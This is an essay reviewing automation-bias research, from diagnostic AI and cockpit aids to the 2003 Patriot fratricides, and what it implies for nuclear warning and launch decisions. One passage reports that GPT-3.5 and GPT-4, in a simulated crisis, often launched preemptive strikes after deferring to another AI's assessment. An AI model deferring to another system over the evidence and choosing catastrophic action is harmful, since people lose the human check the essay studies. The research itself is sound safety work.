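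The study's design makes these figures look worse than they would be in ordinary practice. Nobody read the films unaided, so the 60-point drop compares readings made with wrong advice to readings made with correct advice, and part of it reflects how much the correct advice helped. A deployed product that was wrong about 30 percent of the time would also soon lose its users' trust. But ten correct answers were enough to establish the system's credibility, and a warning system may have years of them.

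*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports on a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong support pushed accuracy significantly below the professionals' baseline. People have good reason to trust a warning system that has often helped them, but the same trust makes their decisions less accurate when the system is wrong.

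### Faulty advice from language models

A chatbot gives fluent reasons for its answer, which could help doctors spot a wrong answer or make that answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o recommendations that contained no errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

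Graders who did not know which advice a physician had received scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by nearly 30 points, to about 62 percent.

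These physicians still got most of the cases with deliberately flawed advice right, a much better record than the radiologists had. Part of the reason may be that consulting the advice was optional. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that about 70 percent of the physicians did so. Those who never opened the chatbot could not be misled by it, so the physicians who read the flawed advice probably overrode it less often than the group's figures suggest. The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, not with no advice, so its results cannot separate the harm of the errors from the loss of good help.

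Seeing how the model reached its answer did not reliably protect doctors either. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) had physicians diagnose rare blood diseases first alone, then with a model's diagnosis, and then with its step-by-step reasoning as well. When the model was biased toward a wrong answer, the physicians' own answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the reasoning did not reduce the effect. They did tend to rate the biased responses lower, so some of them evidently noticed a problem. The estimate is very imprecise (its confidence interval runs from 6 to more than 5,800), and an unchanged answer can also mean that a doctor ignored bad advice. The study is therefore weak evidence that doctors defer to models, and better evidence that explanations do not solve the problem.

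*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; final version in *Nature Medicine*, August 2026), the largest of the recent studies, reports two experiments in which 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians judged skin conditions with an AI model that offered different kinds of explanation. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia DBMI, the biomedical informatics department where Xu works, explanations written by a language model raised the public's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Both effects were the largest of any type of explanation.

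The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and gave a convincing rationale. Xu explains that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while for someone less experienced "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence." In a launch decision, the president's expertise is much closer to a patient's than to a physician's. A briefing that gives fluent reasons to think an attack is real would make the warning easier to believe, whether or not it was correct.

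The physicians were less resilient when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own. They deferred to it more, and a language model's explanation shown first had a particularly strong effect. Warning officers are always in that position, because they have nothing to judge until a satellite and its software have reported something. They could still look at the radar data before learning the software's confidence level, if someone designed the screen that way.

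### What experience protects against

Experience helped in some of these studies and not in others. Very experienced radiologists caught wrong ratings more than twice as often as beginners. Columbia DBMI reports that medical students deferred to wrong dermatology advice noticeably more than practicing doctors did. But Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were, if anything, more likely to miss what the automation missed, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that experts are susceptible too.

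The difference may come from the kind of experience each group has. A radiologist with 15 years in practice has seen a very large number of mammograms and can judge one without the software. An airline pilot with 15 years in glass cockpits has spent much of that time with an alerting system that was nearly always right, and has seldom had to diagnose an engine without it. Doing the task builds the knowledge needed to reject a wrong output, whereas working with a reliable aid may mostly teach people to accept what it reports.

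*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) comes close to testing this idea, although that was not its aim. Physicians recruited online treated patients for an invented illness, "Lyndsay syndrome," with an experimental drug. An AI had labeled each of 60 patients as highly or lowly sensitive to the drug, but the labels did not predict who would benefit. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it, whatever their label. After each patient, the physicians learned whether that person had recovered.

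Participants gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients labeled "high" and 56 percent of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, though the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the "high" patients and rated its effectiveness for them at 67.6, though the correct rating was zero.

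The labels affected what the physicians could learn. To learn whether a drug is useless for "high" patients, a doctor has to withhold it from some of them and see whether they recover. These physicians left only six or seven of the 30 untreated and saw about 16 recover after treatment, which seemed to confirm the label. Physicians who called the AI reliable in the first experiment were no more likely to be influenced by it than those who did not.

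The physicians behaved much like the general public had in an earlier version of the same study. Their training did not help, because Lyndsay syndrome is an invented disease and nobody has clinical experience of it. The setup was artificial, the participants' profession was self-reported, and they had no reason to suspect a bad classifier. But no warning officer has ever seen a massed nuclear attack, just as no physician has seen Lyndsay syndrome. Officers do have long experience of test launches and false tracks, so their expertise should help them more with familiar kinds of false alarm than with unfamiliar ones.

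People can also lose expertise. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports in a 2026 article on AI supervision that endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies became less proficient at the task. The Space Force's filter for false missile tracks could have a similar effect. Operators who discard false tracks by hand constantly practice recognizing them. With the filter, they will get much less practice, and the tracks that remain will be the ones that were hardest for the software.

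### Where the aid helps on balance

Automated aids can still be useful in medicine. The strongest evidence in their favor is Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with the software's marks to help them.

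Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the standard group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent with AI. Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues published the follow-up in *The Lancet* in 2026, which counted the cancers that surfaced between screenings. The AI group had 1.55 of these per 1,000 women and the standard group had 1.76, a difference that could be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. In both groups, 98.5 percent of women without cancer got the all-clear.

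This trial is far better evidence than any of the laboratory studies, because the patients, the cancers and the software were all real. But it measured the average result of the whole screening arrangement, not how often radiologists overruled the software when it gave a low score to a woman with cancer. It didn't need to measure that, since patients benefit if the arrangement misses fewer cancers overall. A health service that screens a hundred thousand women can accept a few errors that no radiologist catches if the arrangement prevents a larger number, but a government that faces one alarm cannot spread its errors over many cases.

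Screening also includes follow-up tests that can catch a false alarm. A woman whose mammogram looks suspicious comes back for more images and perhaps a biopsy, and doctors start treatment only after a different test has confirmed the cancer, so a false alarm causes her some anxious days. The equivalent in nuclear warning is a radar confirmation that arrives before the deadline.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. The model is now long out of date, but the physicians' reluctance to rely on it is still relevant. Epocrates, a clinical reference service,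 summarizes a 2026 JAMA article reporting that this kind of aversion to algorithms appears in about 75 percent of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts.

The same summary cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Collaboration improved the results when the people were better than the model on their own, and made them worse when the model was better. This is probably because a person who knows more than the model can tell which of its answers to accept. If so, human review is most useful on tasks that people already do well. Nobody can pick out a missile plume from raw infrared data better than software can. A human reviewer probably adds the most by judging whether a war is plausible this week, which an experienced officer may well do better than software.

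The physicians in the GPT-4 trial and Dratsch's radiologists seem to have opposite faults, perhaps because they received the machine's advice differently. The radiologists saw a single suggested rating next to the image, without asking for it, after ten correct suggestions. The physicians had to decide to consult the model, think of a question and read the reply. A missile warning is more like the suggested rating because it is unrequested, brief and backed by a record of reliable service, so deference is the more likely fault in a warning center.

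### What haste changes

Few researchers have varied the time available and measured what happens when the aid is wrong. Emely Rosbach and colleagues did so in 2024 with 28 pathology experts, who estimated what share of the cells in tissue images were tumor cells. They first judged the images alone and then with advice from an AI system, with and without a time limit. On average the advice made them more accurate, but in 7 percent of cases they dropped a correct estimate after wrong advice.

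Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make them worse. Hurried pathologists gave the wrong advice more weight, and their final answers were less accurate. Rosbach's sample was small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency.

A 2022 study by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues suggests that time pressure also affects how often people accept wrong advice. Online participants predicted students' results with the help of an AI, and when its prediction was wrong, those given more time were less likely to follow it. These participants were amateurs on an unfamiliar task, whereas the pathologists were professionals who had already formed their own estimate before seeing the advice. Forming a view first may help people keep to it when they are in a hurry, which would fit Xu's finding about physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

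The distinction between how often people defer to a machine and how far wrong they go matters less for a launch decision, which is yes or no, than for a tumor estimate, which can be off by five points or by forty. But people earlier in the chain give graded judgments. A commander who reports high confidence after two minutes, but would have reported medium confidence after ten, has made a more severe error of the kind that Rosbach found, and that error could easily change the president's decision.

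These experiments probably understate the effect of a deadline, because checking was easy in all of them. Skitka's students had only to glance at a gauge on the same screen, and the pathologists had the image in front of them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. An officer who doubts a warning may have to phone a radar site, and the answer could come after the deadline.

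### A leader who acts once

It is unclear how much of this applies to a president. Warning officers resemble the people in the experiments because they do the same work with the same equipment every day. A president takes part in a few exercises at most, may have had little to do with missile warning before taking office, and would face a real alert perhaps once.

An override rate of 35 percent is an average, and individuals vary widely. In Skitka's first experiment, one student rejected all six wrong instructions and 23 percent of the students rejected none. The average is what matters when there are many operators, but when one president decides, the outcome depends on how that particular person responds to wrong output, which voters cannot learn from any study in advance.

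A president never finds out which warnings would have been wrong, but this lack of feedback may matter less than it seems. Vinas and colleagues gave physicians feedback 60 times in a row, and most of them still believed the false labels. Exercises that include false alarms would have to show participants what evidence distinguished the false alarm from a real attack, not only whether they answered correctly.

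Two differences should make a president more likely than the people in these experiments to reject a false alarm. First, the stakes are far higher than in any laboratory, which should make a person look harder for reasons to wait. It is hard to say how much this would help, because all the pilots in the simulator shut down the engine, even though they were presumably trying to fly as they would in a real plane, where their lives would depend on such decisions. Second, an attack is improbable. A radiologist has good reason to think an AI rating is probably right, but a president who is told in peacetime that hundreds of missiles are on the way has strong reason to suspect the equipment before looking at any evidence. None of these experiments gave participants such a good reason for doubt.

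That reason weakens when tension is high, and it does not replace evidence. Skitka's unaided students got almost all 12 events right because they had gauges they knew were always accurate. The aided students had the same gauges and could have checked them at any time. A president has no such gauge and depends on somebody in the chain having checked one.

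## Is automated analysis safer than automated advice?

Governments that promise a human launch decision have mostly left themselves free to automate the steps before it. Their policy assumes that a machine that interprets evidence is safer than one that recommends a response. Experiments since 1990 partly support this. People usually cope better with a wrong interpretation than with wrong advice, provided they have several possible responses and time to compare them. A president warned of incoming missiles may lack both the options and the time.

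### The engineering advice and its reasons

The best-known argument for dividing the work this way comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which set out the four stages. They wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. They proposed judging a design first by its effect on the operator's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill, and then by how reliable the machine is and how much harm a wrong action would do.

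On these criteria they accepted a high degree of automation for acquisition and analysis if the machine was reliable, but for decision selection only where mistakes would do little harm. Where mistakes could be disastrous, the machine should at most suggest options and leave the choice to a person.

Their reason was that people keep track of a situation by working on it. People are less likely to notice changes made by someone or something else, and an operator who no longer weighs the evidence to reach a decision gradually loses track of the situation. That operator is then less likely to notice if the machine chooses badly. A machine that only analyzes leaves the operator some of this work. Someone who learns that a valve is stuck still has to decide what to do about it, and while deciding may notice that the pressure readings don't fit.

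They made an exception for emergencies that leave a person no time to act. A nuclear reactor drops its control rods automatically because its operators could not be relied on to do it fast enough. Launch under attack also leaves very little time, which favors automating the decision. But an unnecessary launch could start a nuclear war, which is far worse than the money lost in an unnecessary reactor shutdown, and this favors leaving the decision to a person.

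### Naming the problem or naming the response

In 1990 Crocoll and Coury compared automated analysis with automated advice. Their participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. Some had an aid that reported what the aircraft was, some had one that recommended a response, and some had both. When the aid was right, all three versions helped about equally. When it was wrong, performance suffered least among the people who had been told only what the aircraft was.

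Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar but less stable pattern in 2007. Eighteen people in a simulated command post matched friendly units with enemy targets under time pressure. An information aid listed the possible pairings and their distances, while three decision aids ranked the pairings or picked among them. When the aids were right 80 percent of the time, their errors reduced accuracy more with the decision aids than with the information aid. When they were right only 60 percent of the time, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds. The information aid was also very different from a warning system's verdict, because it listed distances without giving an answer.

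The test most clearly relevant to a nuclear warning used commercial pilots. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder described it in 2001 in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches, most of them with ice building up on the wings or tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. The aids were right 70 percent of the time.

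Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), who were developing the icing system, reported that pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information. At those rates, an aid that is right 70 percent of the time would lead to stalls in about 39 percent of cases, more than with no aid. It would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to do as well as no aid.

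These figures combine results from the two displays. Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information hurt pilots' performance more with the command display, and more when the type of icing was unfamiliar. They concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But pilots with a wrong status display also did worse than pilots with no aid.

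The reason is probably that pilots already know one standard response to each diagnosis. A pilot should lower the nose and add power if ice stalls the wing, but pull back if it stalls the tail. So although the status display left the pilots to choose the response, a report of ice on the tail comes close to telling a trained pilot to pull back.

Bragg and colleagues drew a more qualified lesson from the same experiment. They thought a command display might be preferable when a pilot has to respond at once, even at the risk of some wrong actions, and a status display when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time. A missile warning calls for a fast response, and a wrong response would have very severe consequences, so their rule doesn't clearly favor either display.

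### Eighteen experiments pooled

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that had varied the degree of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated, and again by their results. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

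More automation went with better routine performance (0.51) and worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34). The pattern was much stronger (0.68 and −0.90) in the six experiments where automation went beyond analysis to selecting decisions. The team concluded that the danger grows most at that step, and advised designers to keep people involved in choosing actions wherever they may have to take over.

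The −0.90 is weaker evidence for automating analysis but going no further than it looks. It seems to average only two experiments, since few of the six tested a breakdown. Tau also measures how consistently results point one way, not how large the harm is. Almost all the experiments used students or other novices.

More important for nuclear warning, "breakdown" here meant that the automation stopped and people had to do its job by hand. The equivalent would be a satellite system that stops working, whereas in a false alarm the system keeps running and reports something untrue. The team counted following wrong output as a sign of lost situation awareness, and there the link was weaker (−0.29). Of the 11 experiments with data on awareness, five found that automation reduced it, four found no effect and two found that automation increased it.

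### The dispute over real operators

Researchers still dispute whether this trade-off holds outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they handled failures no worse. Jamieson and Skraaning warned designers against extending results from simple tasks to complex work.

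Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. ("Lumberjack" refers to the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.) A valve in the plant failed, but the aid that guided crews through a test procedure worked throughout. Wickens and colleagues also objected that eight crews per condition were too few to establish that an effect is absent, and that the crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

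The objection about the valve is convincing. A crew using a working aid to find a faulty valve is like a warning center using working software to find a real missile, and hardly anyone doubts that software helps with that. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the software reports a missile that does not exist. Still, Wickens and colleagues conceded that their own evidence did not come from real operators in complex settings, and called the question open.

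Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that people in a complex control task performed most consistently at the highest level of automation, with less workload even during disruptions. Consistency means that participants' results varied little, which would be good if they were all right and very bad if they all accepted the same error. However, research on simulated air traffic control, with automation that switched on and off as needed, found that people adapted better when it took over acquisition or implementation than when it took over analysis or decision-making. That would make analysis, like decision-making, one of the riskier stages to automate.

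Weapons policy often favors having a machine find and identify the target and a person release the weapon. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) tested this arrangement with simulated weapon release. Pilots who kept the final step responded faster on a monitoring task than pilots working under full automation. That is a good reason not to automate the last step, but faster responses don't show that pilots would notice when the computer has picked the wrong target.

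### Machines that only identify an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied an AI system that only interprets images. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of military aircraft and gave them seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. Participants did not have to decide whether to shoot. They then saw an answer from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their own answer.

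People with the least background in AI changed their answer after about 20 percent of AI opinions. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with a little more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people too trusting. But participants had identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than chance, so they often had good reason to take another opinion.

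*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the task in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, and is the closest thing to a published test of this kind on military officers. Counting all trials, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 516 (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9 percent) for 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The study's statistical model estimates that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. Those would be override rates of 92 and 82 percent, far above those of the students and radiologists in other experiments.

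The true rates were probably lower. Each cadet did five easy rounds, and an AI gave its opinion in four of the nine conditions. That makes about 520 trials, almost exactly the number reported, so the totals seem to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If both were wrong, the cadet had nothing to override, yet the trial would count as resistance to bad advice. The same problem would inflate the study's estimate of algorithm aversion, about 45 percent of trials in both groups, by counting people who were right from the start.

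The cadets' lead over the public should remain after this correction. The public's first answers were wrong more often (their practice score was 52 percent, against 77 percent for the cadets), so wrong advice contradicted them less often and had fewer chances to mislead them. The lead also remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. It is less clear whether West Point's training explains the lead, since the academy selects its students and the public survey took place three years earlier.

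The aid's description also affected the cadets. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials when they heard that it had "undergone extensive testing and training," and in 4.6 percent when they heard that it was still in testing. Whether the aid was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they knew. But the researchers had assigned the descriptions at random, so the "tested" aid was wrong as often as the other, and its description raised the cadets' trust without giving them any information about the case in front of them.

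### A warning like Petrov's

An undergraduate thesis simulated the launch decision more closely by putting 113 people in a position like Petrov's. Participants read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they had 105 seconds to review 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first.

Some participants saw only the indicators, while others also saw a risk assessment that they believed came from an AI trained on military data. After each of the first four crises, everyone learned what had happened. The AI had been right every time for one group but had once given another a clearly unreasonable alarm. In the last crisis, the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI reported a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a preemptive strike.

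| Participants | Launched in the last crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had always been right | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

These percentages are consistent with 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44. With such small groups, the real effect of a trusted AI could be from about 5 to 40 percentage points. The participants were volunteers, and two thirds had no relevant expertise. No group received the same assessment from a human expert, so some of the effect may come from trust in any credible adviser.

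The result is still the most direct evidence that an AI's reliable record can lead people to launch even when evidence they can read for themselves points the other way. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the analysis, because the AI also recommended a strike. That recommendation may not have been necessary. Across all five crises, participants became more likely than not to strike once their own estimate of the risk passed about 61 percent, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67 percent was past that point.

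Seeing the AI fail once seems to have completely restored people's skepticism. That makes planned failures in training attractive, but the last crisis included only an unjustified warning. People who had seen the AI fail might have dismissed a justified warning just as quickly.

The thesis also tested the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same crises. Without the AI assessment, neither launched in the last crisis. When the assessment came from an AI with a record of accuracy, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four of ten. Both models are long out of date, but a government that uses one program to check another should still withhold the first program's conclusion from the second.

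### When an analysis leaves one answer

An honest analysis can leave a leader more freedom than a recommendation, because a recommendation to launch already depends on someone else's threshold for launching. If the system instead reports the probability of an attack, each president can apply their own threshold.

Much of this advantage disappears when the system reports a category instead of a number. Suppose "high confidence" means anything above 90 percent. That is enough for a president who requires 90 percent or less, but one who requires 99 percent cannot tell whether the estimate is 91 or 99.9.

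Procedures can remove the rest of automated analysis's safety advantage. In the experiments that favor status displays, people still had to work out which action the status called for, which gave them a chance to notice that something did not fit. A rule that assigns one response to each status removes that step. A deadline has much the same effect, because it leaves no time to look for another response or ask what else could explain the signal.

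A report of "attack, high confidence" does not logically require a launch, but a president who wants to launch the silo missiles before they are hit has little time to consider alternatives. Under a policy of riding out an attack, the same report would leave most of the decision open. Whether a machine's analysis amounts to advice therefore depends partly on launch policy, which a government could change without changing the software.

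Automated analysis may in one respect be harder to resist than automated advice. A recommendation to launch is plainly an opinion, which a president can reject, while "five missiles inbound" sounds like a fact even when software has inferred it. Nobody has tested whether leaders find such reports harder to reject.

### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies tested how trained warning officers judge a false attack report when only the machine's role varies. An experiment could do this by giving officers the same simulated crisis with different screens.

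| Screen | Example |
|---|---|
| Readings only | Satellite: five heat sources. Radar: no objects. |
| Readings and analysis | The same readings, with "Attack, high confidence" |
| Readings and advice | The same readings, with "Recommend launch" |
| Readings, analysis and advice | All of the above |

Half the officers in each group would have two minutes to decide, and the other half ten. Half could only launch or do nothing, while the rest could also disperse bombers or wait for confirmation. The crises would include real attacks as well as false alarms. Another group, which the thesis lacked, should get the same analysis from a human.

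If the advice from 2000 holds for nuclear warning, officers with analysis alone will reject more false reports than officers with a recommendation, regardless of how much time they have or what the rules are. If analysis works as advice, the two groups will do equally badly when time is short and they can only launch or do nothing. Their results will differ when they have more time and more options.

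The choice of participants matters in studies of automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that five of the nine studies it counted as showing the bias used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in. All four studies that found no such bias used experts on tasks from their own work. *What is Human in Judgment?* recommends testing sergeants, members of other services and mid-career officers, and using teams to see what happens when standing procedures tell people to trust the machine.

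The main obstacle is the number of officers needed. If each person faced one false report, researchers would need about 95 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 60 percent override rate from a 40 percent one. The four screens, two deadlines and two sets of rules make 16 groups, or roughly 1,500 officers, not counting those advised by a human. Giving each officer several false reports would reduce the number needed but teach them to expect false reports, which real warning crews rarely have reason to do. A practical compromise would be to run the full design on officers from many branches, then repeat only the two-minute comparison between analysis and advice with warning crews on their own equipment.

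## The Patriot shootings of 2003

Nobody has run that experiment, but US Army Patriot missile crews faced a rougher version of it in combat during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Their equipment reported incoming missiles, and they had a minute or less to decide whether each report was correct. Twice the report was wrong, and Patriot missiles destroyed allied aircraft, killing three airmen. The military calls this fratricide, the mistaken killing of one's own or allied forces. In a third incident, an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to the pilot's plane.

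### Two modes of firing

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a van where two people run engagements. The battery reports to a battalion command post, where a tactical director oversees several batteries.

The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it by its flight path and other features, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. This signal is a coded query, and equipment on friendly aircraft replies to it automatically. A friendly plane whose equipment has failed will not reply, and neither will an enemy missile.

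In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after a person approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight.

In both modes the machine detects and classifies the target. The switch changes only what happens if the crew does nothing. Automatic mode is a form of supervisory control, in which a machine runs the process while a person monitors it and can step in. Crews use automatic mode against ballistic missiles because the missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step.

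### The Tornado, March 23

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It was flying at just under 18,000 feet and had begun to descend. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw on its screen the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The missile seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defense and killed both men on the plane.

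This account comes from the summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) says they had less than ten seconds. Hawley may have started counting later, for example when the computer settled on its classification, but neither source explains the difference. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

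The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted kind that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have shown the fault. The airmen had a procedure for returning without working IFF, but to use it they had to know that theirs had failed.

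In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), McCarthy, a graduate student at MIT, points out that the battery relied on a single source of identification. That source also seems to have been counted twice, first by the computer and then by the crew. The computer treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a missile, so when the crew saw that the target had not answered, they learned almost nothing beyond what the symbol on the screen already reflected.

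In practice only the crew could have stopped this launch. They had the authority to wait, but they believed a missile was about to hit them.

### The F-16, March 25

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, a July 2003 news story, the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, and the radar misidentified the plane as an enemy. The pilot thought the battery was an enemy missile site and destroyed its radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

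If that report is right, no one was at the screen to question the machine, and the battery had no human supervision in practice. The Patriot did not fire, but the pilot could not know that it wouldn't. Pilots had come to expect trouble from these radars. One pilot, quoted in Ding's *Machine Failing*, complained that the Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis" and was relieved that there was now one fewer radar.

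The pilot, like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, mistook a friendly system for a hostile one and fired in self-defense.

### The F/A-18, April 2

After the Tornado was lost, some Patriot units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to "ready." Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before the system engaged.

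On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to the command post, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News story on the US Central Command investigation. The tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready, killing White.

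There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The sources disagree about how the jet became the target. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the battery mistook the plane itself for a missile and the command post repeated the mistake. In 2007 Hawley also described the jet as misclassified, but in *Patriot Wars* he argues that the crew probably never knew they had engaged a plane. In that account, their interceptor, a new type with its own seeker, flew toward the false track, looked for a missile and found White's jet instead.

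Ding gives a third version, in which Patriot radars that were close together and followed the same aircraft produced false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks."

These differences affect what a more careful crew could have done. If the radar picked up the jet and the computer misread it, a skeptical operator might have noticed that the "missile" flew like a plane. If the track was an artifact, the operator would have had to recognize that nothing was there. The agreement between the two batteries may also have been weak evidence, because interference between their radars could have misled both at once, though it would have looked like confirmation to the tactical director.

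The tactical director could have stopped the launch by withholding the order, and the battery's operators could have stopped it by leaving the launchers on standby. After the launch, somebody could have aborted the missiles in flight. How long they had is unclear, but according to the investigation report, the staff had to launch quickly to hit the supposed missile.

The second look failed even though a person had to act before anything could fire. The director gave an order without realizing that it was the decision to launch, and so exercised formal authority without having effective control.

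### Two of 11, or three of 12

Hawley puts Patriot's fratricide rate in the war at two of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, while Ding puts it at three of 12, or 25 percent. Hawley counts the nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two allied aircraft that American units fired at. Ding also counts the F-16 as an engagement and a fratricide, although Patriot did not fire at it.

Two of 11 is the better measure of how often crews shot at the wrong target, but with so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

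Patriot units shot down a tiny share of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days of war, so the two shootdowns amounted to about one for every 20,000 flights. Because more than 60 batteries were in the field and many could observe the same flight, the board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to shoot down a friendly aircraft by mistake.

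Even so, almost a fifth of the engagements were wrong, because there was only one enemy missile for about every 4,500 friendly flights. If Iraq had fired one missile instead of nine and the crews had made the same two mistakes, two of the three engagements would have been wrong. The earlier example with invented alarm thresholds showed the same problem. A nuclear warning system in peacetime is like a Patriot force that faces no enemy missiles, so every alarm is false.

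These figures also can't yield an override rate, because the public record covers only the false reports that crews accepted.

### An automatic mode from a nuclear defense system

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. The Army deployed Safeguard briefly in the early 1970s, and the United States then gave it up as part of an arms control treaty.

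Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to "fight the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon at the edge of space." In a nuclear war, people would accept a high risk of error, and few friendly aircraft would be near the targets. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among airliners, allied jets and drones, where objects are much easier to misidentify.

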